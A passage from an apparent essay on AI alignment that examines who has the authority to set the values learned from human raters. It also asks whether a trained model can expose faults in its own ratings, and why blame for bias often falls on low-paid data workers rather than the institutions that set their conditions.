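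Few rater pools have the authority to bind a developer. In Coyne's account, raters have it only if they represent the population and the developer has agreed to be bound, and forty contractors hired for their agreement with the researchers do not qualify. A developer may overrule such contractors, but it can't present the result as the public's choice. Movva and colleagues applied their own safety standard when they reversed votes against refusals, and this is defensible as long as they say so. Coyne warns of *responsibility laundering*, in which a company keeps control but advertises that experts or the public decided, so that they seem to be to blame for any harm.

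The developer's authority is also open to question. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that because people disagree about norms and about how to settle those disagreements, no available theory justifies building one set of norms into an AI system. Doing so may give some people illegitimate authority over others. Coyne shares this worry but sees one advantage in a company openly applying its own preferences, since everyone then knows whom to hold responsible.

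### Is the evidence circular?

A model trained on human judgments may seem to be poor evidence against them, because unreliable judgments should produce an unreliable model, and a reliable model would mean that the judgments were good enough to learn from.

The objection succeeds when the model's output is the only evidence. A model trained on the clinics' ratings can't show that antibiotics for viral sore throats are a mistake, because it has learned to recommend them, but throat swabs can. The heart-attack study avoided this circularity by relying on test results and patients' later health.

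A model that has learned the fault can still help expose it. Suppose the clinics' model also receives the time at which a doctor rated each draft. For the same patient messages, it prefers antibiotics in 30% of cases with a morning time and 45% with a late-afternoon time (these figures are invented too). The doctors can recognize this pattern as a fault because none of them regards the hour as a reason to prescribe. At least one of the two rates must be wrong, although the comparison doesn't show which. The clinics would also have to check the original ratings for the pattern, because the model may have exaggerated it. The triage experiment with rewritten records relied on the same kind of principle, that a patient's sex alone should not change the urgency of an otherwise identical case.

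The reasoning becomes circular if a developer asks a chatbot trained on similar ratings whether the raters' values are sound, because the answer may repeat what raters rewarded. *Justice After Identity* warns that fluent language does not prove moral reliability, and that a model may produce a polished compromise where real disagreement remains. Using automated graders doesn't solve this problem, because people write their instructions, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that such instructions can encourage agreement.

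Any correction has to depend partly on human judgment. A patient's death counts against a doctor's decision only because people agree that it is a bad outcome, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that we cannot distinguish what people want from their mistakes by looking at behaviour alone. But people routinely use judgments they hold firmly to correct ones they hold less firmly. Such a correction is easiest to defend when the raters themselves would accept the judgment it relies on.

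### Who gets the blame?

When a company traces a fault to human judgment, it can end up blaming the people who had the least control over the fault. *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* (Miceli, Posada and Yang, 2021) draws on interviews with data workers in Argentina and Venezuela. Those in Argentina earned the equivalent of $1.80 an hour. One Venezuelan worker was a retired woman whose monthly pension was worth about a dollar. It is hard for people to question instructions when they depend on the work and a platform can ban them for not following those instructions. Miceli and colleagues conclude that much of what researchers call worker bias comes from the power of clients and managers.

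*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), based on several weeks of fieldwork at two companies that label images, found that classifications imposed from above strongly shaped the workers' judgments. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) argues that claims of model neutrality shift responsibility for bias onto the people who label the data.

Similarly, according to *Unreliable numbers*, accident investigators have to stop searching for causes somewhere and typically stop at the human operator. A badly designed device can make this worse by mishandling a correction and logging the result as what the operator entered. A rating form without a "both are bad" option creates the same kind of misleading record. The psychologist James Reason's explanation for blaming the operator, reported in *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)*, is that blaming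 individuals is easier and more satisfying than blaming institutions.

Replacing the raters may not even work. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained little or nothing about which raters would be inconsistent, so a developer could not have used those traits to screen them out. It is more useful to ask whether other competent people, given the same instructions, pay and time, would have made the same choices. If they would, the fault lies with whoever set those conditions. In the pharmacy, that was the chain, which allowed forty seconds per pair. The chain also chose how strongly to train the assistant on the ratings, so it can't attribute the resulting habit entirely to its raters.

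Miceli and colleagues go further and deny that data can ever represent an absolute truth. That claim is too strong for data such as a throat swab result, which can show that a doctor's guess was wrong. The claim fits better where an institution has invented the category. In 2015, Facebook's software cancelled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous people in North America because it did not recognise their names as real. Adding more Indigenous names to the training data would have been an obvious correction. Miceli and colleagues instead ask who decides what a real name is, and whether Facebook needed a real-name policy at all.

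They worry that technical repairs excuse institutions from such questions. They borrow Powles and Nissenbaum's phrase "a seductive diversion" for the endless work of removing bias from systems that perhaps nobody should build. This is a good reason to keep asking those questions after a repair, but it doesn't justify withholding one, since the people whose accounts Facebook had cancelled needed them back whatever happened to the policy. Technical work can also expose its own limits, a role that Abebe and colleagues call *rebuttal*. For example, the care programme's new label corrected most of the bias in the scores but left patients' access to other care unequal.
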